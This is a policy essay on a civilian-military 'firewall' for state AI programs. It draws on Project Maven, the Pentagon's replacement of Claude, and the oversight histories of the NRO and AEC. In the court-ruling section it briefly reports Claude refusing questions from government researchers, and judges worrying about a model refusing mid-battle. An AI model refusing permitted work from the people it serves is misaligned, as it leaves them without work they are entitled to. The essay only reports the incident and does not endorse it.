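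The fund is also open partly because companies need to know about work to bid for it, and 27 governments have to agree on the spending. A single defense department that buys from a few cleared contractors has neither constraint. The fund is still not completely transparent. Member states and the Commission settle the yearly plans, which leaves the European Parliament little say over individual projects, and governments can classify results.

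The civilian rule may not last. In January 2024 the Commission published a paper with three options for dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses. The Commission could keep the existing division, drop the civilian-only rule in parts of the next program, or create a new program for dual-use work. Several university associations wanted to keep the division. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, worth about €175 billion, with looser rules that would allow dual-use research. It also proposed a much larger fund for industry, including about €131 billion for defense, security and space. Neither can start until Parliament and the member states agree on the terms.

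If Europe drops Horizon's civilian-only rule, the change will be a useful test of the displacement argument. If military projects move into Horizon while separate defense funding keeps growing, the rule was probably not holding back much military research. A fall in defense funding outside Horizon would suggest that the rule had been displacing work.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four tests described earlier for judging a precedent. The campus row describes MIT because the evidence on Stanford is thinner.

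| Case | Did the separate program start after the bar? | Did money or staff move? | Did oversight fall? | Without the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus laboratories | Yes, though it was the same laboratory under new control | Yes, the whole laboratory | Somewhat: MIT could no longer refuse projects, but the main ones stayed public | The Navy work would probably have stayed at MIT |
| Contra aid | Yes | The mission moved, with new money from abroad | Sharply | The CIA would have continued, with congressional committees watching |
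| Total Information Awareness | Partly: ARDA already had a similar program | Yes, two main projects, often under the same contracts | Sharply | DARPA would have kept the work longer, then perhaps passed it to intelligence agencies |
| Horizon Europe | Yes, but for other reasons | No | No sign of it | The EU might have funded some defense research inside Horizon |

Total Information Awareness is the best example of work moving into secrecy after a legal ban without anyone having to break the law, but the most important evidence for it comes from anonymous officials and classified projects. Public investigations produced much better evidence on the Contra case, but that case is less like a civilian firewall. The MIT case shows that almost all the barred work can move without becoming much more secret.

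In the three American cases, the bar applied to the organization doing the work, while the people who wanted the work kept their authority and most of their means of paying for it. The Navy still needed missile guidance, the intelligence agencies still wanted data-mining tools, and Reagan still supported the Contras. A civilian firewall for AI would similarly limit the state AI program without reducing the Pentagon's demand or budget. That is a reason to expect a high displacement rate, at least for work that others can do.

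The amount of secrecy depended mostly on where the work went. Draper's laboratory became a nonprofit with an annual report, while Poindexter's projects went to an office at NSA headquarters. Congress could have removed Poindexter's projects from DARPA and still attached conditions, such as an unclassified yearly summary or a requirement to keep the privacy research. A law that bars military work from an AI program could likewise specify who may take over the work and what they must report.

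These cases are a sample biased in both directions. Historians and reporters notice a ban when the work turns up somewhere else, so bans that worked get less attention. President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up offensive biological weapons mostly worked, because the government itself stopped wanting them. The Army destroyed its stocks and part of its research center at Fort Detrick went over to cancer research, although a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin. A displaced program that stayed secret would also be missing from these cases, and it took a plane crash to expose the Contra network.

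## Could a separate military AI program get the chips, people and models it needs?

When Draper's laboratory left MIT, it kept its engineers, equipment and Navy contracts, so the missile work barely paused. A defense agency shut out of a civilian AI program might not have that advantage. It would have to look elsewhere for models, computing power, skilled staff and data, and the second premise of the displacement argument is that it could get them.

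A separate military program would need an enormous amount of computing and perhaps a few hundred people with rare skills to train a frontier model from scratch. Adapting a model that someone else has trained takes far less computing and far fewer people. The program could connect the model to military databases and software, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on military data. The Pentagon mostly adapts models today.

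### Models

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Some reports say seven because the first press release listed only Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and Oracle (2026) announced its agreement the same day. OpenAI and Google make leading models, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. Reflection is a startup backed by Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are included mainly for their cloud computing and Nvidia for its chips, although several of them also make models.

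The Department of War has disclosed few terms of its agreements with AI companies. According to *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the companies will supply their AI for "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 networks handle secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The department gave no prices or dates, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts.

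For unclassified work, the Pentagon has a separate platform called GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 and had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, by the department's count. Google's Gemini was the main model until August 31, 2026, when the department added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT arrived only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), while an official boasted of installing a version of Gemini within four days of its release. Both are probably true, since a new version from a supplier the Pentagon has already approved should need much less checking than a new supplier.

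A good model is also less useful on a government network. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much as four hours on government systems, because the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox on GenAI.mil. But the department claims that its personnel have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. Perhaps some offices have tools that others lack. Either way, much of the military's difficulty with AI in 2026 comes from its own networks and approval rules, and barring weapons work from a civilian program would not make these better or worse.

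### Computing power

A separate program that wanted to train its own frontier model would need far more than a subscription. Take a training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, the size above which a draft treaty discussed below would restrict training. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. If it averages 40% of that, finishing the run in 90 days takes

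10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 320,000 chips

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At a rough price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $10 billion before anyone paid for buildings or electricity. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost about $1.4 billion, if someone had that many to spare. Newer chips do more for the money, so these figures are only a guide. But even $10 billion is about 1% of the Pentagon's annual budget.

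Chips would be harder to get. A large civilian program might already have bought most of the supply, and a military program would then have to wait, though perhaps not for long. Under the U.S.-China Commission's proposal, the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies the top priority rating for defense orders. That would put the civilian program at the front of the line, but the Secretary, whose department the firewall shuts out of that program, could presumably do the same for a military one.

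Fine-tuning needs much less computing. Even a very large fine-tuning run, with a hundredth of the computing, would occupy about 3,200 of the same chips for three months. A defense agency could rent that many from any of the big cloud companies, and three of those companies already have agreements to work on its classified networks. The agency would also need chips to run the finished model, and for a model with a million users this can be the larger cost. But it can buy that capacity gradually and doesn't need it all in one place.

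### Skilled staff

People are probably harder to get than chips. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, while most federal pay scales stop at around $200,000 a year, so a government office could not compete for the best researchers on salary. Many would also turn down military work at any salary, and some could not get a security clearance because they are foreign citizens. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (2026) mentions that the best American researchers might be reluctant to join any government project. Barring weapons work from the civilian program would make military recruiting harder, because researchers who want to serve the country without building weapons could join the civilian program instead.

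The Pentagon has got around the problem by contracting for the companies' engineers' work along with their models. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The records cover four contracts from July 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and every contract includes a clause setting up a two-way exchange of information with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department.

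Much of the paperwork is redacted, so it is not clear how many engineers this involves or how much time they spend on it. But the arrangement suits a military program that adapts existing models, because the engineers keep their company salaries and shares and the Pentagon gets the few people who know a particular model well. It would help much less with training a rival model, because the companies have little reason to lend staff to build a competitor.

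### Data

A firewall would affect data less than any other input, because the military already owns the most valuable military data. Until recently, commercial models on classified networks could read secret documents to answer a question but were not trained on them. In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would hold a copy of the model and the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials would first test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

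If the plan goes ahead, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the model, and nobody outside the military could reproduce that data. Outsiders could not reproduce the NNSA's warhead data either, and the NNSA would keep that data if weapons work were removed from the Genesis Mission.

A firewall would be more likely to deprive the civilian program of military data than to deprive the military program of civilian data. That might be a good thing, since a model that has never seen a warhead design cannot leak one. The main exception is scientific data. If a civilian program built a huge private collection of experiments on new materials, weapons designers would want it but could get it only if the charter let the program share it.

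### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon has lost an AI supplier over weapons at least twice, in 2018 and 2026, and both cases give some idea of how quickly it can find another.

Project Maven began in 2017 and aimed to have software pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018, several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the company to get out of "the business of war", and a few resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, and published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

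The project continued after Google left. Google had given nine months' notice, so there may have been no gap in the work. Other contractors, including the image-recognition company Clarifai, were already involved, and by the end of 2019 the press was reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, had taken over Google's role. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had to accept limits like Google's from the companies that replaced it.

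Maven is now much larger than the project Google left. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly making it a "program of record", which would make it easier for the rest of the military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Google itself dropped its promise not to work on weapons in February 2025, signed one of the $200 million contracts five months later, and was one of the eight companies on the classified networks in 2026.

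So the displacement rate for Google's part of Maven was about 1, and the work became no more secret. But many companies could build software that recognized trucks in video in 2018, while only a handful can train a frontier model, so the Anthropic case is more informative.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced commercial model on the government's classified networks. By early 2026 the Pentagon depended on it there, and this dependence troubled Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael said on a podcast that his alarm began after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning that the company might cut off access during a fight, when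 the Pentagon had no alternative.

Negotiations then broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On February 27, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within hours of the ban. It accepted the "lawful purposes" language, although it kept some safeguards of its own. On paper, then, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in an afternoon. Actually replacing Claude took more than seven months:

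| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth sets a six-month deadline; OpenAI signs |
| May 1 | Eight companies agree to supply classified networks |
| August 27 | The deadline passes with Claude still in use |
| September 10 | Michael puts the share of classified work already moved at about 90% |
| October 5 | The Pentagon tells the BBC that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

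The September figure comes from Vincent, and it means the officials who claimed almost 100% in August were too optimistic. Michael may have been too optimistic as well when he told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, and Michael had an obvious interest in making the change look easy.

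The delay was partly technical. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported in March that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's Claude code. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass its own security review.

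Michael says that soldiers who use Maven like the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok much faster than either. No independent test comparing these replacements with Claude is public. People kept using Claude during a war, against orders from the top of the department, which suggests that not all of them agreed with Michael, or that switching in the middle of a campaign seemed riskier than disobeying. Both explanations are probably partly right.

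### The terms of the replacement

The Pentagon has used the dispute to get better terms from other AI companies. It now insists on lawful use as the only limit and on having several suppliers, so that no single company's refusal can matter much. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in an updated OpenAI contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

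OpenAI says the clause comes from an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. That may be true, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. Whichever version is final, the clause shows what the Pentagon wanted from a supplier.

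This case is about who supplies the model. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT or Grok is now put to either of the barred uses, controlling a fully autonomous weapon or helping to monitor Americans. By October, the displacement rate for Claude's ordinary work, such as sorting intelligence, was close to 1. Nobody outside the government can say what the rate is for the two barred uses, which caused the dispute.

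Accounts also differ on how much Anthropic forbade. Most mention only the two uses, but Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the company's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's terms were quite close to a civilian firewall; otherwise they were much narrower, and the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a state program refused all weapons work.

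### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one.

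The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to any supplier that wants to limit military use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on two incidents, one in which Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency and one in which Anthropic objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to worry that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during a battle, and held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required a hostile motive.

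Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief filed on October 20, arguing that the ruling would discourage other developers from setting their own limits (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

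For now the ban stands, though it may have a gap. In October the Pentagon claimed to have stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. On November 20 Michael was more guarded. He told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That leaves room for other uses, possibly of Mythos, the model that the NSA had been so reluctant to give up. In May, Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch software flaws.

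Mythos is still the best evidence against the second premise, because a successful state AI program would have the same kind of lead over other models, and perhaps a much larger one.

### If one program held a monopoly

Forethought's note describes the condition under which a firewall could bind. It proposes that the United States and a group of allies develop AGI together through an organization modeled on Intelsat, the international body that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making chips. The organization would hire one or more companies to do the work.

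Under the draft treaty, no member could train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the organization approved and could check that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. The organization could change this limit, and would have to as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model every year, then after three years a run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

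The limit binds governments as well as companies, unlike the many AI rules that exempt the military. The draft has no general ban on weapons work. If the members added one, the Pentagon could not use the program's model for weapons and could not legally train its own to match it. Secretly training one would be difficult, because it would mean hiding a few hundred thousand chips and a power supply big enough for a small city. The members also include the countries that make the machines and many of the parts for chip factories, and they could stop selling to anyone who broke the limit.

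The plan also tries to stop any one country from taking the finished model. The organization would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and give each founding member a part. It could use a method called secret sharing, in which, for example, any six of nine holders can recover the whole but five learn nothing. Releasing the weights would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have only 52%, so it could block a release but not order one. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders together would have 67%, barely enough for a release.

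This would severely restrict the most powerful military in the world, and it is hard to imagine Congress accepting it soon. The note describes the plan as unfinished and its details as probably wrong. It also concedes that Washington might not accept one feature, switches that would let leaders of the other founding countries shut down the data centers. The author has since become less sure that an international project is a good idea, partly because ordinary commercial pressure might be enough to make AI safe.

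### What a copy changes

Even a complete monopoly on training does little to prevent military use if a defense agency can get the model's weights, which can be copied in hours. A limit of 10^27 operations applies to training a model, not to running one. The agency can run the model on its own computers and fine-tune it on secret data with perhaps a hundredth of the computing used to train it, far below the limit. It does not need the researchers who made the model.

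A general model differs from most of what earlier firewalls covered because it can be copied. If NASA had given the Air Force a Saturn rocket, the Air Force would still have needed a factory to build another. A copy of a model can serve every office in the Pentagon at once. The secret work can also come at the end, when an agency adds its own data and connects the model to its weapons, so the civilian program might never know how the military was using it.

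If the program kept improving its model and gave the Pentagon nothing more, the military's copy would fall behind at a rate that depends on the pace of progress. The draft treaty's rules on weights would prevent even the first copy, but the military could still benefit from the program's models in other ways. Under the draft, outsiders can buy access to models that the organization chooses to offer, so an agency could use one over the internet like any other customer. It could also collect the answers and use them to train a smaller model of its own, a technique called distillation. Secret work would be harder this way, because officials could not send classified documents to a computer outside their own networks.

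### When the displacement rate would be high

Suppose a firewall bars 100 military projects that the state wants. Sixty, such as summarizing intelligence reports or planning supply flights, would run well enough on a model a year or two old. The other forty need the best model in the world, perhaps because they involve finding flaws in an enemy's software that the enemy's AI has missed.

If private companies sell models about as good as the program's, almost all 100 projects can move, and the displacement rate is close to 1 after some months of disruption. This is roughly the situation in 2026, except that there is no state program at the frontier for the work to move from. With such models on sale, much of the work would be done outside a state program anyway, which would count as coexistence.

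If the program is far ahead and keeps its model to itself, only the sixty projects can move, so the rate is 0.6. That is above the simplest break-even rate of 0.5 from the earlier formula but below the 0.75 that applies when an integrated program would attract 50% more work. The firewall probably does more good than this comparison shows, because the forty projects it stops are likely to include the most dangerous ones. But they may also include the defensive work that a country would most regret losing.

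If the charter then lets the Pentagon have a copy, the rate goes back to nearly 1. This would probably happen faster than in the Anthropic case, because officials would be adding one model from a government source instead of approving several new suppliers.

The middle case depends on a lead that might not last. In September, explaining why he wanted several suppliers, Michael said that the leading AI company changes every month or even every week. He was exaggerating, but if the program were only a few months ahead of private companies, a firewall would delay military work for about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. The delay would last years only if the program stayed well ahead or the law stopped everyone else from catching up.

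## Is military work less overseen when it is separate?

The Pentagon could probably get models good enough for most of its projects without a state AI program, so a firewall might move a good deal of military work elsewhere. The displacement argument then depends on its third premise, that the work would be more secret there and outsiders would have less power over it. American history offers two long tests of that premise. The NRO ran spy satellites separately from the civilian space agency. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), by contrast, was a civilian agency that also designed and built the country's nuclear weapons.

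Oversight is easier to compare if it is broken into things that can be checked:

1. Which members of Congress and their staff know about the program, and how much?
2. Does the government publish its budget?
3. Can auditors and outside experts examine it?
4. Can courts and journalists get its records?

All four questions are about learning what a program does. Outsiders also need some way to change it, which in the United States is mostly Congress's control of funding. The first question matters most because members cannot cut or redirect a program they have never heard of.

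### Five congressmen

Congress funded the NRO from the start, but few members knew it. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), a history the agency published, reports that Melvin Laird, a congressman who later became Secretary of Defense, recalled that only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the office when it was new. The money was listed under vague names in the defense budget. The four Armed Services and Appropriations subcommittees responsible for overseeing all intelligence work typically met five times a year in the 1960s, for a few hours. They had fewer than thirty staff, most without clearance for intelligence matters.

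Secrecy was only part of the reason. Laurie also mentions that satellites were hard for busy legislators to understand and that members could not tell voters about their work on them. Many members trusted the officials in charge and preferred not to know too much. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said there was information he "would rather not have".

All of this was also true of the CIA, whose existence was public. One CIA officer recalled that officials "practically had to beg" the appropriations committees for hearings, and that years could pass without a budget hearing. The NRO's separation from NASA therefore explains little of the weak oversight. Congress generally left intelligence agencies alone, and a reconnaissance office inside a civilian agency would probably have dealt with the same few chairmen.

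Oversight of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) tightened in the mid-1970s, though its place in the government did not change. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and two congressional investigations followed. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House did so in July 1977. Both had staff with the highest clearances. The NRO's existence remained hidden from the public after the investigations, but the new committees knew about it and asked questions. Gerald Dineen, an assistant secretary of defense, said that oversight was now "conducted in earnest".

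The committees also had some influence. When the NRO was developing two new satellite systems in the late 1970s, Congress would pay for only one. In 1988 senators reportedly threatened to oppose a missile treaty with the Soviet Union unless President Reagan backed new satellites to check Soviet compliance, and he agreed. The government did not publicly acknowledge the program until four years later. So a secret program can have reasonably good congressional oversight, and critics of a firewall should say whether they are worried about secrecy from the public or from Congress.

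### The headquarters

The limits of that oversight became clear in 1994. The NRO had decided to move its scattered offices into one complex of about a million square feet in Chantilly, Virginia. The aerospace company Rockwell began building it in 1991, and the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the cover story described it as a defense contractor's facility. The Senate Intelligence Committee supported the consolidation but later said it had never learned the full cost, which its chairman, Dennis DeConcini, put at about $350 million.

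The transcript of the August 1994 hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), shows how a committee can know about a project without understanding it. In November 1992 the NRO told the committee's staff that the building would cost $175 per square foot, covering everything except taxes, utilities, furniture and office supplies, but gave no total. For 1.06 million square feet, that comes to about $186 million, roughly half of the $347 million on a chart the NRO gave the committee's auditors in 1994. The staff also searched the transcripts of every closed hearing at which former NRO director Martin Faga had appeared and found that he never mentioned the complex.

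Part of the trouble was that the NRO put the construction money in its "base", a lump of routine operating costs, instead of listing the building separately. In the conference report on the fiscal 1991 intelligence act, lawmakers had required prior approval for land and buildings. The committee's vice chairman, John Warner, said the NRO had never specifically asked for that approval. But he also said the committee had known about the building and could have cut off the money if it was not getting enough detail. DeConcini admitted that the committee "came up short".

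NRO officials denied hiding anything and produced four years of correspondence with Congress about the move. Members of the House Intelligence Committee largely took their side, and one said that some senators needed to do their homework. Both accounts can be true, because the NRO had disclosed pieces of the project and nobody in the Senate had put them together until the Senate committee's auditors did in 1994. The Senate committee then suspended $50 million in construction funds and capped the total at $310 million. Congress also required any intelligence construction project above $750,000 to have its own line in the budget.

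### The unspent billions

A much larger dispute followed in 1995, when Congress learned that the NRO had accumulated unspent money. The first estimate was $1.7 billion, a later review raised it to $3.7 billion, and members cited $4 billion in a House debate in May 1996. The NRO's supporters said that keeping money in reserve in case expensive satellites were delayed was necessary and legal. Senator Robert Kerrey, by then the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said that no funds were lost or misspent.

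More worryingly, secrecy within the NRO had kept its own leaders from knowing the total. Until 1992 the agency consisted of separate Air Force, CIA and Navy programs, each with its own accounts and each secret from the others. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), Senate investigators were then taking their first close look at the NRO's accounting, nineteen years after the Senate set up its intelligence committee.

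The NRO's two top officials lost their jobs as a result in February 1996, Lewthwaite reported in *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*. Congress moved $820 million from the agency to peacekeeping in Bosnia, after already taking $1.2 billion from it. Congress also required the President to report on efforts to fix the problems, which Clinton did that April in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on the Intelligence Community Budget* (1996).

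Government auditors had done no better than Congress. The Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General's *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) found that the NRO supervised satellite development closely but was lax about nearly everything else, and had no adequate way to track its property. The NRO's inspector general held the post under an agency directive rather than a statute. The director had lacked confidence in the inspector general, who did not consistently check whether his recommendations were followed. The agency's founding documents did not define its relationship with its outside overseers. Congress established the inspector general's office in law in 2010 and four years later made its head a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation.

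The government began publishing budget figures even later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007) noted that neither Congress nor the executive branch regularly published even the total for all intelligence agencies. Later that year, Congress required the total to be published annually, but the NRO's budget is still secret. The public knows that it was about $10.3 billion in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the intelligence budget.

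The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigns against unnecessary secrecy, also got some records through the courts. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had to process FAS's request for a budget document. FAS's *National Reconnaissance Office* page lists censored budget justifications for most years from 2007 to 2014. These give outsiders some information, but far less than NASA publishes about itself every year.

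### The NRO's view

Laurie gives a much more favorable account of the whole history. He thinks the NRO's relationship with Congress contradicts the usual picture of the executive and legislative branches as adversaries, and that Congress consistently supported the agency while encouraging sound management. He says the satellites succeeded so fast partly because Congress asked few questions and gave quick approvals in the 1960s. He also says the reforms of the late 1990s made the NRO a model of financial accountability for other agencies.

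An agency's own historian has reasons to be kind to it, and much of his evidence for a good relationship with Congress shows that Congress liked the satellites, not that it examined them. But he does not hide the unrecorded briefings or the missing billions, and he is right that Congress eventually got its way in every dispute about money.

Congress did not always want more openness. In 2000 a commission led by Senator Bob Kerrey and Representative Porter Goss, both senior members of the intelligence committees, recommended a new satellite office hidden more deeply inside the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and exempt from many procurement rules. Kerrey wanted the agency to "get back to black". His view had changed a good deal since 1994, when he sat on the committee that held the hearing on the NRO's headquarters.

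Two other members of Congress, the leaders of a House subcommittee, worried about separation itself. Until 2005 the NRO's director had always been a senior Air Force official. When the Pentagon gave the job to someone with no Air Force post, the two members warned Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the Air Force would find it harder to oversee national security work in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Split-Up in Space* (2006). The Pentagon gave the new director an Air Force title within a few months. This supports the third premise a little, because separate programs lose supervisors who understand the work. But the Air Force is itself part of the military, and the members were mainly concerned about badly run purchases and a shortage of skilled officers.

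### Weapons inside a civilian agency

The AEC took over the Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947. Its five civilian commissioners were responsible for bombs, reactors and much of the country's nuclear physics research. It was an integrated program in the sense used here, though Congress had given it to civilians after a long fight with supporters of military control.

The military kept a strong voice in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the commissioners had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of officers on weapons matters, including how much nuclear material to set aside for weapons. If the officers disagreed with a decision, they could take it to the heads of the armed services, who could appeal to the President. The law also required a serving officer to run the division responsible for weapons. The Pentagon had its own nuclear organization,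 which trained crews to assemble and handle the bombs. Putting weapons work under a civilian commission therefore did not prevent a separate military program, but civilians did keep control over some things. In 1948, for example, the Pentagon asked President Truman for custody of the bombs, and he refused.

Congress created an unusually powerful committee to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each chamber and its own staff, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It could write legislation for both chambers and later authorized the AEC's budget. Spy satellites had far weaker oversight in the same years. Senators knew about the difference, and in 1956 thirty-two of them, led by Mike Mansfield, proposed a single committee to oversee the CIA, modeled on the Joint Committee. Eisenhower and the powerful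 chairman of the Armed Services Committee opposed the idea, and it failed.

Even so, the committee's knowledge had gaps. In its first years members did not know how many bombs the country had, partly because they preferred not to ask. It did most of its work on weapons behind closed doors. It also strongly supported the weapons program it oversaw. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and in 1951 he called for spending several billion dollars a year on atomic weapons. The committee held officials to account mainly for building too few bombs. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants oversight to restrain weapons work, and the break-even formula's assumption that work inside the civilian program does less harm per project would be doubtful here.

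Outside experts had better access to the AEC than they ever had to the early NRO. The AEC had a General Advisory Committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. In October 1949 the members present unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the AEC to go ahead three months later. The public had learned about the debate only because a senator on the Joint Committee mentioned it on television, and the scientists' report stayed secret until the 1970s. In 1953 the Joint Committee's former staff director said Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the AEC took away his clearance the next year, which made it risky for advisers to oppose a weapon.

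The courts were little help. In the 1950s sheep ranchers in Utah sued the government, blaming fallout from AEC tests for killing thousands of their animals, and lost. In 1982 the same judge concluded that officials had deceived him by withholding evidence, but an appeals court overturned his finding. The AEC was a public agency, so the ranchers at least knew whom to sue, but nobody could have sued the NRO in the 1960s because the government kept its existence secret.

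### Secrecy in civilian nuclear science

The AEC's secrecy rules applied to much more than weapons. The 1946 act created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. Reactor designs for power stations were therefore secret by default, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954. Research on fusion power stayed secret until 1958, although a fusion power plant is very different from a hydrogen bomb.

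Political suspicion spread in the same way. In 1949, newspaper controversy over a communist student with an AEC fellowship led Congress to require FBI investigations of all the fellows, including those who would never have access to secret information.

Officials also used secrecy rules to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents about experiments on people should stay secret if publishing them might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium during and just after the war, and a presidential committee published a full account only in 1995.

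Most of the AEC's science was more open than this. From 1946 the laboratory at Oak Ridge shipped radioactive isotopes to hospitals and universities, and the AEC paid for accelerators where physicists published freely. The agency kept some laboratories mostly open and others mostly closed. So mixing weapons and civilian work didn't make everything secret, but it made the civilian work closest to weapons much more secret than it needed to be.

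It is less clear that integration caused this. The restricted data rule covers a subject, not an agency, and it outlived both the AEC, which Congress broke up in 1974, and the Joint Committee, which Congress abolished in 1977. If the Army had built the bombs and a civilian agency had built the reactors, Congress might well have passed the same rule. But a civilian agency without weapons would have had more reason to argue against it. When the Pentagon wanted NASA to encrypt its ocean data, NASA refused and eventually won. The AEC's commissioners had to protect the bomb program themselves, so in any such dispute they had reasons to favor secrecy as well as to oppose it.

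AI could make this problem worse. Suppose a state AI program trains one model on scientific papers and then adds data on warhead design. If the model can repeat or reconstruct the warhead data, the model itself would probably count as restricted data, and the program could no longer give it to a hospital. The Department of Energy can avoid this by keeping a separate copy of the model for weapons, as the NNSA's classified cloud system allows. The civilian side then stays open, but the weapons work is almost as hard to see as it would be in another agency.

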